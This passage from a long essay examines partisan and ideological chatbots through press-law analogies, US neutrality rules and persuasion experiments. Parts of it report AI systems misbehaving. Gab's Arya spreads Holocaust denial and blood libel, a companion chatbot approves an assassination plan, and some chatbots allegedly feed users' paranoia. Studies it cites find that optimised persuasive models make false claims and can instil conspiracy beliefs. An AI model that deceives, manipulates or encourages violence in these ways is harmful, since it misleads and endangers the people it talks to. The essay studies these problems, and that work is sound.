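The Supreme Court treated newspapers the opposite way in *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974). Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader, was running for the Florida legislature when the *Miami Herald* printed two editorials against him. A 1913 state law entitled him to a free reply, as prominent as the original, but the paper refused to print one. Tornillo's side argued that in 1791, when the states ratified the First Amendment, many papers were "intensely partisan" but starting one was cheap, so together they offered a wide range of opinion. By the 1970s chains owned nearly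 half of American dailies, and only 4% of large cities had effective competition between papers. The judges took this argument seriously but unanimously struck down the law. They reasoned that ordering editors to print something interferes with their judgement as much as forbidding them to print it. They also thought that editors who had to print replies might avoid controversy, as broadcasters had predicted five years earlier.

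In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to social media. Texas had forbidden platforms with more than 50 million monthly users to remove or demote posts because of their viewpoint. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not worked out everything the law covered, but the majority said Texas would probably lose over Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. It reasoned that choosing which posts to show is an editorial decision, even for a company that accepts nearly all of them, and that a state may not override that decision "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A state may use other means to keep the market open, such as competition law.

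European countries often require balance from broadcasters but not from newspapers. British law requires broadcasters to report the news with due impartiality, while newspapers have no such duty and regularly tell their readers how to vote. Germany's public broadcasters must offer a broad range of views, but its newspapers may take sides. Moldova licenses broadcasters but not newspapers, and in 2022 the European Court of Human Rights upheld its decision to withdraw the licence of NIT, a television channel whose news had persistently favoured the Communist Party, then in opposition.

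Small community models are more like the newspapers of 1791 than like television. No physical limit restricts their number, and RightWingGPT showed how cheap they are to make. General-purpose chatbots are more like the dominant city newspapers of the 1970s, because a few companies reach most of the public. *Tornillo* suggests that such reach is not enough to justify compulsory balance in the United States. European courts have been more willing to impose duties on a medium because of its influence, so a duty of balance for the largest chatbots would be easier to defend there.

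### How a chatbot differs from a newspaper

Everyone who bought *L'Humanité* on a given day got much the same paper, and rivals could quote it and answer it. Tornillo knew what to reply to because he could read the editorials. But if a party's chatbot tells ten thousand voters in private conversations that a candidate took bribes, she may never find out.

A chatbot can also fit its answers to the person asking. It could promise a pensioner higher spending and a business owner lower taxes, and neither would see the other's conversation. Canvassers can do this too, but a party has a limited number of them, and some will refuse or talk to journalists.

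A party can exercise something like a newspaper editor's judgement over a chatbot, even though nobody reads the chatbot's replies before users do. An editor reads articles before publication and answers for them afterwards, but the majority in *Moody* also counted YouTube's methods as editorial judgement. YouTube's staff don't watch every video. They write standards and use software to apply them, much as a party trains a model on its manifesto and writes its system prompt. The judges left open the case of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the company's own. By the same logic, a chatbot that agrees with whatever each user believes has a weaker claim to editorial freedom than one with a consistent party line. Courts have not settled whether the law will treat a model's output as speech at all.

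The largest difference between partisan chatbots and party newspapers is that many people use chatbots as reference works. Readers of a party paper know who owns it and discount what it prints, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about tax policy may expect the kind of answer an encyclopedia gives. A party could change that expectation by putting its name at the top of every conversation.

An open-weight model is in one respect more public than a newspaper, because rivals and journalists can download it, ask it thousands of questions and publish the results. But they would be testing only the weights. If the party runs the model as a service with its own system prompt, the service may behave differently, as Arya apparently did in the two tests of it.

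The analogy with the press fits a partisan model much better when users know who is behind the model, when it gives everyone the same positions, and when outsiders can find out what it tells people. A model whose sponsor is hidden, or that tells each voter something different, lacks features that made a partisan press tolerable.

### What counts as propaganda

People often call a message propaganda when they only mean that they disagree with it. A more useful definition is one that people can apply whether or not they share the speaker's politics. By one such definition, a message that promotes a party or cause is propaganda if it conceals its sponsor, states falsehoods as fact, or contradicts what other listeners are told. The table applies these tests to the party chatbot in Case C and to Arya.

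| Feature | How to check it | Case C | Arya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed sponsor | See whether ordinary users can tell who runs the model and whether it claims to be neutral | Present | Absent on Gab, less clear on X |
| False statements of fact | Ask questions with documented answers and compare the errors with the original model's | Present at least in its claim to be neutral | Present |
| Answers that shift with the listener | Ask the same question as several different kinds of voter | Depends on how the party built it | No good evidence of it |

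All models make mistakes, so a few wrong answers prove little. Errors would be stronger evidence of bias if they consistently helped the sponsor and the original model did not make them. A tester could put the same 200 questions about voting records and budgets to the party's model and to the open-weight model it came from. If the party's model exaggerated only its opponents' tax plans and the original did not exaggerate them, the likely cause would be the retraining or the party's instructions.

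Arya clearly fails on facts. Gilbert reports in *Gab's Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* that the instructions Arya listed in 2024 also told it to oppose vaccines. When users on X revived the medieval lie that Jews murder Christian children, Gab's chatbot affirmed it, according to an analysis in The Jerusalem Post. Arya doesn't seem to tailor its views to the user, since it encouraged even the merely curious user in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests. It is therefore fairly open propaganda. Gab's customers know whose views they are getting, but not that many of the factual claims are false.

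The third test has to distinguish a difference in emphasis from a contradiction. A candidate who talks to farmers about subsidies and to students about rent is not deceiving anybody. The problem begins when the positions conflict, for example if a chatbot tells landlords that the party will abolish rent control and tells tenants that the party will keep it.

This definition misses deception by omission. A party chatbot could name its sponsor, get every fact right and never mention that a rival party has a housing policy. Partisan newspapers do the same, and readers who want to learn about that policy have to look elsewhere. If omissions counted as propaganda, nearly all campaigning would qualify, and someone would have to decide what a fair account must include.

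Calling something propaganda in this sense does not show that the state may ban it. Newspapers print false claims too, and American law mostly allows this unless a claim damages a particular person's reputation. Justice Byron White stressed in *Tornillo* that the press had never been entirely free from liability for such falsehoods. But a false claim about vaccines, or that an election was stolen, usually has no individual victim who could sue.

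### Demands for balance in the United States

American officials have recently pressured AI companies in the name of neutrality, by setting conditions for government purchases or threatening to enforce consumer law.

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, someone had asked their chatbots to rank the last five presidents "from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism", and ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. Bailey called this "propaganda masquerading as fact" and suggested it might break the state's law against deceptive business practices. He demanded all internal records on how the companies select or censor their models' inputs.

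A ranking of presidents on antisemitism is a judgement. Bailey could point to the move of the US embassy to Jerusalem, and a critic could point to other things, but no record settles the order, so the chatbots' answers don't meet the test for false statements of fact. A better argument would have been that a company shouldn't advertise its chatbot as a neutral reporter of facts and then let it rank politicians. But this would apply just as much if the chatbots had put Trump first.

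The companies appeared to have a strong legal defence. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a New York regulator could not use her power over insurers to punish the political speech of the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer in *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* that Bailey likewise could not use the threat of a consumer-protection case to change how a chatbot ranks the president. Missouri had itself sued the federal government, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, for pressing social networks to remove posts. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, warned that a strong case may not help if companies would rather appease officials than fight them. Bailey had sent no letter to xAI, although its chatbot, Grok, was praising Hitler at about the same time.

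Later that month Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order's main example of a harmful ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which conservatives oppose. The order doesn't cover models sold to the public, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage stating that the government should hesitate to regulate those. At the signing, though, Trump encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology.

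The detailed rules are in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). They never mention DEI. Sellers have to provide an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was built and tested, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, lists of the outputs that safety filters block, and the results of bias tests, such as comparisons of answers to matched political questions. It can end the contract if a seller refuses to correct a violation. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless OMB renews it.

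The memo also exempts models that agencies get under a free, open-source licence, although officials should still check them before use. A community model that an agency downloaded for free would therefore not be subject to the binding rules that apply to a commercial chatbot.

Agencies have started to apply the memo. The Department of Energy (2026) told its contracting staff in May to include both principles in every new order for a language model. In August, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026) reported on draft contract terms from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government. Companies would have to prove that their models comply and let officials test them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standards were vague and that models produce probable answers, so nobody can guarantee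 perfect accuracy. Hickok (2026) criticised the memo as too weak because it lets sellers evaluate their own products and does little about existing contracts.

On 1 July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, proposed a policy that reaches beyond government purchasing. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would treat a company as potentially deceptive if it steers a model towards undisclosed ideological aims, contrary to what consumers reasonably expect. The FTC's example is a company that alters its model's outputs to comply with Colorado's AI law. Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that even training a chatbot to avoid discriminatory answers could break the law. The FTC took public comments until the end of July.

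### Does a neutrality rule protect variety?

If the goal is variety between outlets, a rule that makes every model neutral defeats it. The remedy for left-leaning chatbots would be more right-leaning ones, such as RightWingGPT. There may already be less variety than you would expect from the number of products. Grok's answers leaned left on average in Schaul's test, despite its marketing. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) covers a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world.

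Variety between models helps only people who consult more than one, so there is a reasonable case for balance within the largest chatbots. *Red Lion* put listeners first for a similar reason. But someone has to decide what balance requires, and the American examples show that officials may favor their own side. Bailey wanted an explanation for an unflattering answer about a president from his own party. The order on woke AI states neutral principles, but its example is one-sided.

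The federal government's chatbot, launched on America.gov on 29 September 2026, at first contradicted Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election. *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that it soon stopped commenting on past elections, although it still corrected other claims of his. Whether officials ordered the change or engineers were being cautious, the chatbot would no longer answer a factual question. A rule that let the same government define neutrality for private chatbots could have the same effect on them.

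The purchasing rules are easier to defend. A government may choose the tools its staff use, just as it may decline to buy party newspapers for its offices, and private customers can still buy whatever they like. The risk is that companies will find it cheaper to sell everyone the version they built for the federal government.

The memo also has a more promising provision, which forbids developers to build partisan judgements into a model on purpose "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A chatbot that openly announced its party's line could meet that condition, but an agency would still have trouble justifying the purchase because the memo also demands "neutral, nonpartisan tools". The FTC similarly accepts that a company might avoid deceiving people by describing its model's aims truthfully. Both rules at least partly allow a slant that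 the user knows about, which is how newspapers have traditionally worked.

The FTC's version still has a serious flaw. Officials would have to judge whether a model's output was steered without an unsteered output to compare it with, since every stage of training shapes a model's values. The FTC assumes that consumers expect truth and accuracy, and then treats safeguards against discrimination as a possible departure from them. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Officials could avoid most of these problems with a narrower rule, under which they would check whether the company said whose views the model promotes and whether that was true.

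### Disclosure, replies and rivals

Disclosure is the remedy that best fits the analogy with the press, because it informs the audience without changing the speaker's message. The simplest form is to name the sponsor. British law already requires digital campaign material to carry an imprint saying who is behind it, and a party chatbot could show one at the start of each conversation. A single notice on a website's front page would not be enough, since people may reach the chatbot through another app. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the FTC wants companies to repeat their disclosures clearly and conspicuously.

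Disclosing values is harder because a label such as "conservative" can be wrong, as Schaul's results for Arya suggest. It is better to disclose what the operator did by publishing the system prompt, the main sources of the retraining data and the name of whoever paid. After someone changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, xAI began publishing them, and TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* names Anthropic as one of the few other large companies that did so. But a published prompt doesn't reveal values trained into the weights, and outsiders can't easily confirm that the company is using the version it published.

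Disclosure rules can also go too far. In *Moody*, the judges said that a disclosure rule is unconstitutional if it unduly burdens expression, and a lower court had thought that explaining millions of moderation decisions a day would do so. By that standard, a one-line label on a chatbot is a light burden, but explaining each answer would be a heavy one. Naming the sponsor can also endanger dissidents who run a model to discuss what their government censors. The duty to disclose should therefore cover parties and candidates, who already operate in public, rather than everyone who publishes a model.

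A right of reply is common in Europe. French law gives it to anyone a newspaper names, and German law gives it to anyone about whom a paper makes a factual claim. *Tornillo* rules out compulsory replies in American newspapers, although Justice William Brennan noted that the decision did not cover laws that make a paper retract a proven libel. One of the judges' reasons, that replies take up column space, is weaker for chatbots. But people usually don't know what a chatbot has said about them in private, so they can't ask to reply. A workable version would be closer to a retraction than a reply, letting a candidate who discovers a false claim, perhaps by testing the chatbot, require its operator to correct it for all users.

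A party could instead train its chatbot to present the other side when users ask. But Mill insisted, in a passage that the judges quoted in *Red Lion*, that people should hear arguments from those who actually believe them. By that standard, a link to the rival party's chatbot would be better than a summary from its opponents.

Access to rival models has the strongest support in the cases. The majority in *Moody* named competition law as a legitimate way to protect variety, and the judges in *Tornillo* cited a scholar who preferred measures that encourage more outlets. For AI, a government could stop dominant companies from shutting out smaller models, or pay for computing power on equal terms for all parties. This helps voters who compare models, but not those who don't know that their chatbot has a sponsor, so disclosure of sponsors has to come first.

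Disputes about accuracy also need a forum. When the *Tornillo* judges ruled, American journalists had just set up a voluntary National News Council to examine complaints, and Britain had a Press Council. A similar body for chatbots could publish its findings without the power to punish, but it would depend on operators cooperating.

### The three cases as publications

In Case A, the elders' assistant is like a parish newsletter. People who use it know whose doctrine it contains, and the elders don't owe them a feminist's reply. The comparison weakens because the assistant answers a particular woman about her own job, while a newsletter is written for a general readership. Press freedom therefore protects the teaching that a wife should obey her husband, but not a false statement that the law requires her to.

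The forum in Case B resembles a racist newspaper. It could publish in the United States, but hate-speech laws might stop it in many European countries. Its claims about the minority are false, so if members release the model to promote hostility toward that minority, the model is propaganda under the definition above. A label would change little, because anyone who downloads the model probably knows what it contains, and a right of reply works poorly when the target is a whole group. Critics can still publish tests of the model, and a host can decline to store it, just as an editor can decline an article.

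The party in Case C may run a chatbot that argues for it as hard as the newspaper *Vorwärts* argued for the Social Democrats. The party may not hide its name or present the chatbot's answers as neutral, because people accept partisan papers as part of a free press partly on the understanding that readers can tell whose they are. A label would end the concealment, but the chatbot would still be propaganda if it misstated opponents' records or made incompatible promises to different voters, and rivals would need access to its answers to prove that it had.

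## Do ideological models change beliefs or lead to harm?

Labelling the chatbot in Case C is worthwhile only if a party's chatbot can change voters' minds. Mill's principle and militant democracy depend on similar facts, the first on who gets hurt and the second on whether a movement could win. Researchers have measured short-term changes of opinion well, but they know far less about people who choose an ideological model and use it for months, or about how those people then treat others.

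### Two large experiments

In December 2025 *Nature* and *Science* each published a study of political conversations with chatbots. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American part of the *Nature* study, in which researchers randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes of conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. *Studies* (The Star, 2025) reports that similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved opposing voters by up to 10 points.

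Myers and Rosenbluth (2025) report in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland also said the conversation had persuaded them to support the chatbot's candidate, compared with one in 25 in the United States. They also report that a short conversation was about four times as persuasive as television advertisements from recent American presidential elections. About a third of the effect in the United States remained after a month, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

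The *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), was much larger and dealt with policies instead of candidates. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, they moved by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points if they had disagreed at the start. Among people who had talked with GPT-4o and were surveyed again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

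These are large effects for a nine-minute conversation. The American result is probably smaller because nearly everyone already had a firm opinion of Trump, while many British participants may never have thought much about the policy they discussed. That suggests a party chatbot would influence people's views on an obscure tax proposal more than their choice of president.

### What makes a model persuasive

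Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight persuasion strategies. Supplying plenty of facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". Recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values and deep canvassing, in which campaigners listen sympathetically and swap personal stories, both worked less well than the plain instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Similarly, in one trial by the *Nature* researchers, telling chatbots not to use facts cut persuasion by about half.

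Several changes made the models in the *Science* study more persuasive, and most of those made them less accurate.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 compared with the plain instruction | For the newer GPT-4o, 62% of claims accurate, against 78% under other instructions |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | +3.5 | Share of accurate claims down 12.5 points |
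| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most (open models) | +2.3 | Down 2.2 points |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.3, which could be chance | Up 4.9 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | Better among open models that had the same later training |

The third row matters most for open-weight models. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. At each turn, the system wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A small party could therefore have a persuasive chatbot without renting one from a large company.

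Fine-tuning, which is closer to how communities usually realign a model, added almost nothing to persuasiveness. Training a model on sermons probably changes what it argues for more than how well it argues.

Adapting arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points, even when the model knew the person's age, party and reasons for their opinion. This weakens the worry that party chatbots would win over voters by finding the perfect argument for each one.

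Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But in the combination of conditions that the researchers estimated would be most persuasive, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors may be a side effect of making so many claims. A large Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A rule requiring accuracy would therefore remove some falsehoods, but it would not make a partisan chatbot harmless, because a truthful model can still persuade people with plenty of selected facts.

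A commentary on the *Nature* study, quoted in Nature Asia (2025), warns that persuasive AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". Chatbots that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning ones, although an AI tool checked the claims and may itself be biased.

### Conspiracy theories

Chatbots can also talk people out of false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. A version of GPT-4 then argued against the theory for three rounds. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

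Several of the same researchers later tested whether a model could also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), more than 2,700 Americans talked with GPT-4o about a theory they were unsure of, and the model argued either for or against it. With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o increased belief when arguing for a theory about as much as it reduced belief when arguing against one. The version with safeguards had similar effects.

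Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced its ability to promote the conspiracy theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Accuracy seems to matter more here than in ordinary politics, probably because few true facts support a conspiracy theory, while many support either side of an argument about tax. Arya often brought up such theories unprompted, so its users may be at some risk of acquiring new false beliefs. A floor that required accuracy would do more good in Arya's case than in Case C.

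### Knowing and choosing a model's slant

Most of the experiments above instructed a neutral product to argue one side. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares that with a model's ordinary behaviour. In some conversations with American participants, the model was instructed to argue an assigned side, and in others only to stay on topic and behave naturally. The paper concludes that models influence political attitudes, but warns against predicting the direction from a model's average politics, since a model that is liberal overall may be conservative about the climate.

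Telling people that a model is slanted can reduce its influence on them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most economists, and ChatGPT tried to change their minds. Two of the four groups first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The stronger version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party. The warnings made ChatGPT less persuasive.

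This supports putting the party's name on its chatbot in Case C, at least for voters who dislike the party. It gives much less reason to expect a label to protect the party's supporters, who may trust the chatbot more once they see the name. The same goes for users of the elders' assistant, who already know whose doctrine it contains.

Partisan labels can also have good effects. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) describes conversations with chatbots that presented themselves as Democratic or Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, for example when a "Republican" chatbot agreed with a Democrat. This happened even though only about 73% of participants correctly identified whether their chatbot mostly agreed with them. But a party that wants its chatbot to follow the party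 line has little reason to build one that defies expectations.

Outside experiments, people choose their chatbots, so most users of a partisan model will probably agree with it already. When participants in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) could pick a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot to check facts, 88.8% of liberals and 64.2% of conservatives picked the one on their own side. The split was less complete than one might expect, since more than a third of conservatives and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot.

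Experiments that randomly assign people to partisan models probably exaggerate how many minds those models change, because people normally choose their own chatbots. A Republican who would never open a Democratic chatbot can't be persuaded by it. But a model can also keep people from changing their minds, which a study that measures only changes in belief will miss. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) argues that overly agreeable chatbots can entrench beliefs, so that contradictory evidence no longer changes them. If a young member of the forum in Case B would have outgrown its contempt for the minority, a model that prevents this by confirming the contempt does harm without changing any opinion.

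Averages can hide larger effects on the people for whom they matter most. In the British study, participants who started out opposed changed their views more than the rest. In the congregation in Case A, most members may already accept that a wife should obey her husband, so the assistant can hardly change their views. It has more room to persuade a woman who doubts the teaching, and she is also the one most likely to ask about a job her husband opposes.

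### Outside the laboratory

People in these experiments talked to the chatbot because a researcher asked them to. Ethan Porter, who studies disinformation at George Washington University, told Myers and Rosenbluth that outside an experiment it will be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots". Hackenburg and colleagues also note that long conversations full of information work best, but that few people may want them outside a survey.

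Participants in the *Nature* study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. That could have made them more guarded than voters who think they are consulting a neutral source, as in Case C, so the study may underestimate the effect of an AI with a hidden sponsor.

Studies disagree on whether conversation is more persuasive than a single message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive exchanges and tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. In the British study, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word text by the same model. The British result deserves more weight because of its sample size, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat its figures as exact.

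As a rough calculation, suppose a party gets 5% of its opponents to talk to its chatbot, and 4% of those switch, as in the United States. The party would win over 0.2% of its opponents. At the Canadian and Polish rate it would win over 0.5%, and some of these people would switch back before polling day. Such a gain could decide a very close election, but it would not bring a fringe party to power. A court applying the German test of capacity would therefore need to know how many people use a chatbot as well as how persuasive it is.

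Voters seem willing to ask a general-purpose chatbot for help deciding how to vote. The New Republic (2026) describes a Californian who faced a list of 61 candidates for governor, gave Anthropic's Claude his ballot and asked which candidates fitted his values. He finished in half an hour. A woman in Los Angeles County photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, but they suggest that a hidden slant in a popular assistant could reach people who would never visit a party's website.

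### How many people use ideological chatbots?

Estimating the influence of ideological models requires knowing how many people talk with them every week, which most of the available figures don't measure. GPT-4chan's 1,400 downloads don't show how many people ran it, and Arya's nine million views on X include people who scrolled past its replies.

Early evidence suggests that organised extremists had limited interest in AI. Allchorn's *Global Far-Right Extremist Exploitation of Artificial Intelligence and Alt-Tech* covers 18 public Telegram channels of far-right groups and leaders in the UK, the United States, Australia and New Zealand from October 2023 to February 2024. Posts about AI probably made up less than 1% to 2% of the total, and most were hostile to it, often describing it as a tool of global control. Some recommended right-wing versions of ChatGPT as alternatives to chatbots the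 groups saw as liberal.

That study is nearly three years old, and it counts posts about AI in public channels, not how much people use AI. Arya has since reached the main app stores. Still, extreme output doesn't show that a model has many users.

### Radicalisation and violence

In *The Terrorism Acts in 2023*, Jonathan Hall (2025), the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reported trying some ready-made "terrorist" chatbots and finding that they would promote terrorism. But he noted that their output depended overwhelmingly on the user's questions. For example, a chatbot playing Osama bin Laden will also provide a recipe for lemon sponge if asked. Hall knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people into terrorism.

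Hall thought it "far more likely" that extremists would use powerful general models for propaganda than build special ones. This is the closest the report comes to a claim that mainstream models pose more risk than purpose-built extremist ones, but Hall was predicting which tools people will use, not comparing the damage each kind of model would do to a given user.

In the best-known case, Jaswant Singh Chail, who had poor mental health, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had told his companion chatbot, a virtual girlfriend named Sarai, about the plan, and it had replied, "That's very wise". When writing the report, Hall knew of no other case in which a chatbot had discussed an attack with the person planning it.

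The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism's *Tell me how to make a bomb* (October 2026) counts at least eleven extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. It also describes interviews in which members of the jihadist group Boko Haram said they used chatbots to improve their explosives and tactics. These findings concern practical help. Someone who asks how to build a bomb usually already has a motive, so a chatbot's involvement in a plot is not evidence that it supplied the ideology.

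There is less evidence that chatbots supply a motive. In *You Talkin' to Me?*, Allen (2025) found only two cases with a political element. One was Chail's. In the other, a 17-year-old in France allegedly used ChatGPT to prepare a jihadist attack and claimed it had helped radicalise them. Allen also describes an American who killed his mother after a chatbot allegedly fed his paranoia about her. No community had realigned the chatbot to its ideology in any of these cases. Allen thinks ordinary chatbots that confirm a lonely user's grievances may be a more likely near-term danger than chatbots built to recruit people.

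A handful of cases can't show how often this happens or what would have happened without the chatbot. Defendants have a reason to blame the chatbot, and several of these people were already ill. Hall notes that the man who attacked worshippers near a London mosque in 2017 was obsessed with a BBC documentary about grooming gangs, but nobody concludes that the BBC should have suppressed it. In a later report, *The Terrorism Acts in 2024*, Hall (2026) adds that attackers increasingly draw on several causes at once, which makes it hard to trace an attack to any one group. Tracing one to a particular model would be at least as hard.

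Testing chatbots avoids some of these problems. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's study of Arya and nine other chatbots, analysts posed as vulnerable people and recorded what the chatbots wrote. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) reports that the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against online extremism, has tested 11 chatbots for radicalisation risk. Such tests can identify a dangerous product before anyone gets hurt, but they can't show how many users would act on its replies.

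Hall suspects that AI may have its greatest effect by spreading conspiracy theories and hostility between groups, which could lead to violence only after a long time. This is the form of cumulative harm most relevant to the forum's model in Case B. Hall thinks the link to any particular attack would be too indirect for terrorism law.

### How to study a community that uses its own model

None of these experiments followed members of a community who were using that community's own model. Researchers could do this without building an illiberal assistant themselves, by working with a denomination that already planned to launch one and could not supply every congregation at once. They would use a lottery to decide which congregations got the assistant now and which waited a year. The lottery should assign whole congregations rather than individual members, because members of the same congregation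 talk to one another.

A third group of congregations could receive the same open-weight model without the religious retraining. Comparing this group with the first would separate the effect of the doctrine from the effect of having a chatbot. Researchers would survey members out of sight of their spouses and elders before the launch, a month after it and a year after it. They would ask whether a wife should obey her husband and whether the law lets her take a job without his consent. They would also ask wives whether they have applied for a job and how often they talk to people outside the church. The researchers would need to trace members who had left, since leaving may be one of the effects.

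The study would have to be large. Suppose it should detect a difference of three points on a 100-point scale, a little less than would remain after a month of the average effect in the British study. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 30² ÷ 3² ≈ 1,570 people.

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the usual values for a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of missing a real effect. Members of one congregation tend to think alike, so each extra member adds less information than a stranger would. If differences between congregations account for 5% of the variation and 50 members of each take part, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, to about 5,400 people, or 108 congregations, in each group. Comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce the required sample, while looking separately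 at members who doubted the teaching from the start would increase it.

Elders who welcome researchers probably run milder assistants than elders who turn them away, so a reassuring result might not hold for the strictest groups. It would also be weak evidence about Case B, because the forum's model demeans people who don't use it. To learn about them, researchers would have to ask members of the minority whether they had come across the model's output and felt less secure. They would also have to check whether forum members who used the model treated the minority worse than forum members who did not.

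## Can members refuse the model or leave the community?

Suppose such a study found that the assistant made women more willing to obey their husbands. Kukathas could reply that nobody had wronged them, because each woman was free to ignore the assistant or leave the congregation. Mill relied on a similar freedom when he opposed suppressing Mormon polygamy by force. Both arguments depend on how able each woman is to refuse or leave.

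### Who can leave

Okin answered this argument in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She agreed that people need a right to leave, but argued that women in groups with illiberal norms need it most and are often raised in ways that make it hard to use. Girls may get less schooling than their brothers, and their parents may marry them off young. A woman who later wants to leave may have small children and no income, and know few people outside the group. Other women may have learned since childhood that their worth depends on their place in the group, so leaving hardly occurs to them.

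Difficulty leaving also affects women who stay. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that complaints carry more weight when they come from people who might otherwise leave. If sons can leave a congregation more easily than daughters, the elders have more reason to listen to the sons.

### What leaving costs

In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political philosopher Brian Barry sorted the costs of leaving a community by whether a state could do anything about them. Intrinsic costs are losses that no government can reverse, such as an excommunicated Catholic's loss of the sacraments. Associative costs come from choices that other people are free to make, as when old friends stop visiting. External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, as when an employer sacks a worker for leaving the employer's church. Barry thought the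 state should act against external costs.

It is sometimes hard to say whether members are free to leave. Hutterite colonies in Canada own everything in common, and in 1970 the country's Supreme Court denied expelled members a share of their colony's property. These members had accepted common ownership when they joined, but people who would have to start again with nothing in middle age if expelled have a strong reason to avoid disagreement.

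Kukathas replies that people can have a right to leave even when leaving is hard. A chief executive who would lose an enormous bonus by resigning is still free to resign. If people were free to leave only when leaving was easy, the state would have to limit how much a community could matter to its members, since the closest communities are the most painful to leave. In *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), Kukathas says the scope of the right depends partly on the role and status of the person who wants to go. That brings him closer to Okin's subject, but he still counts a painful exit as free.

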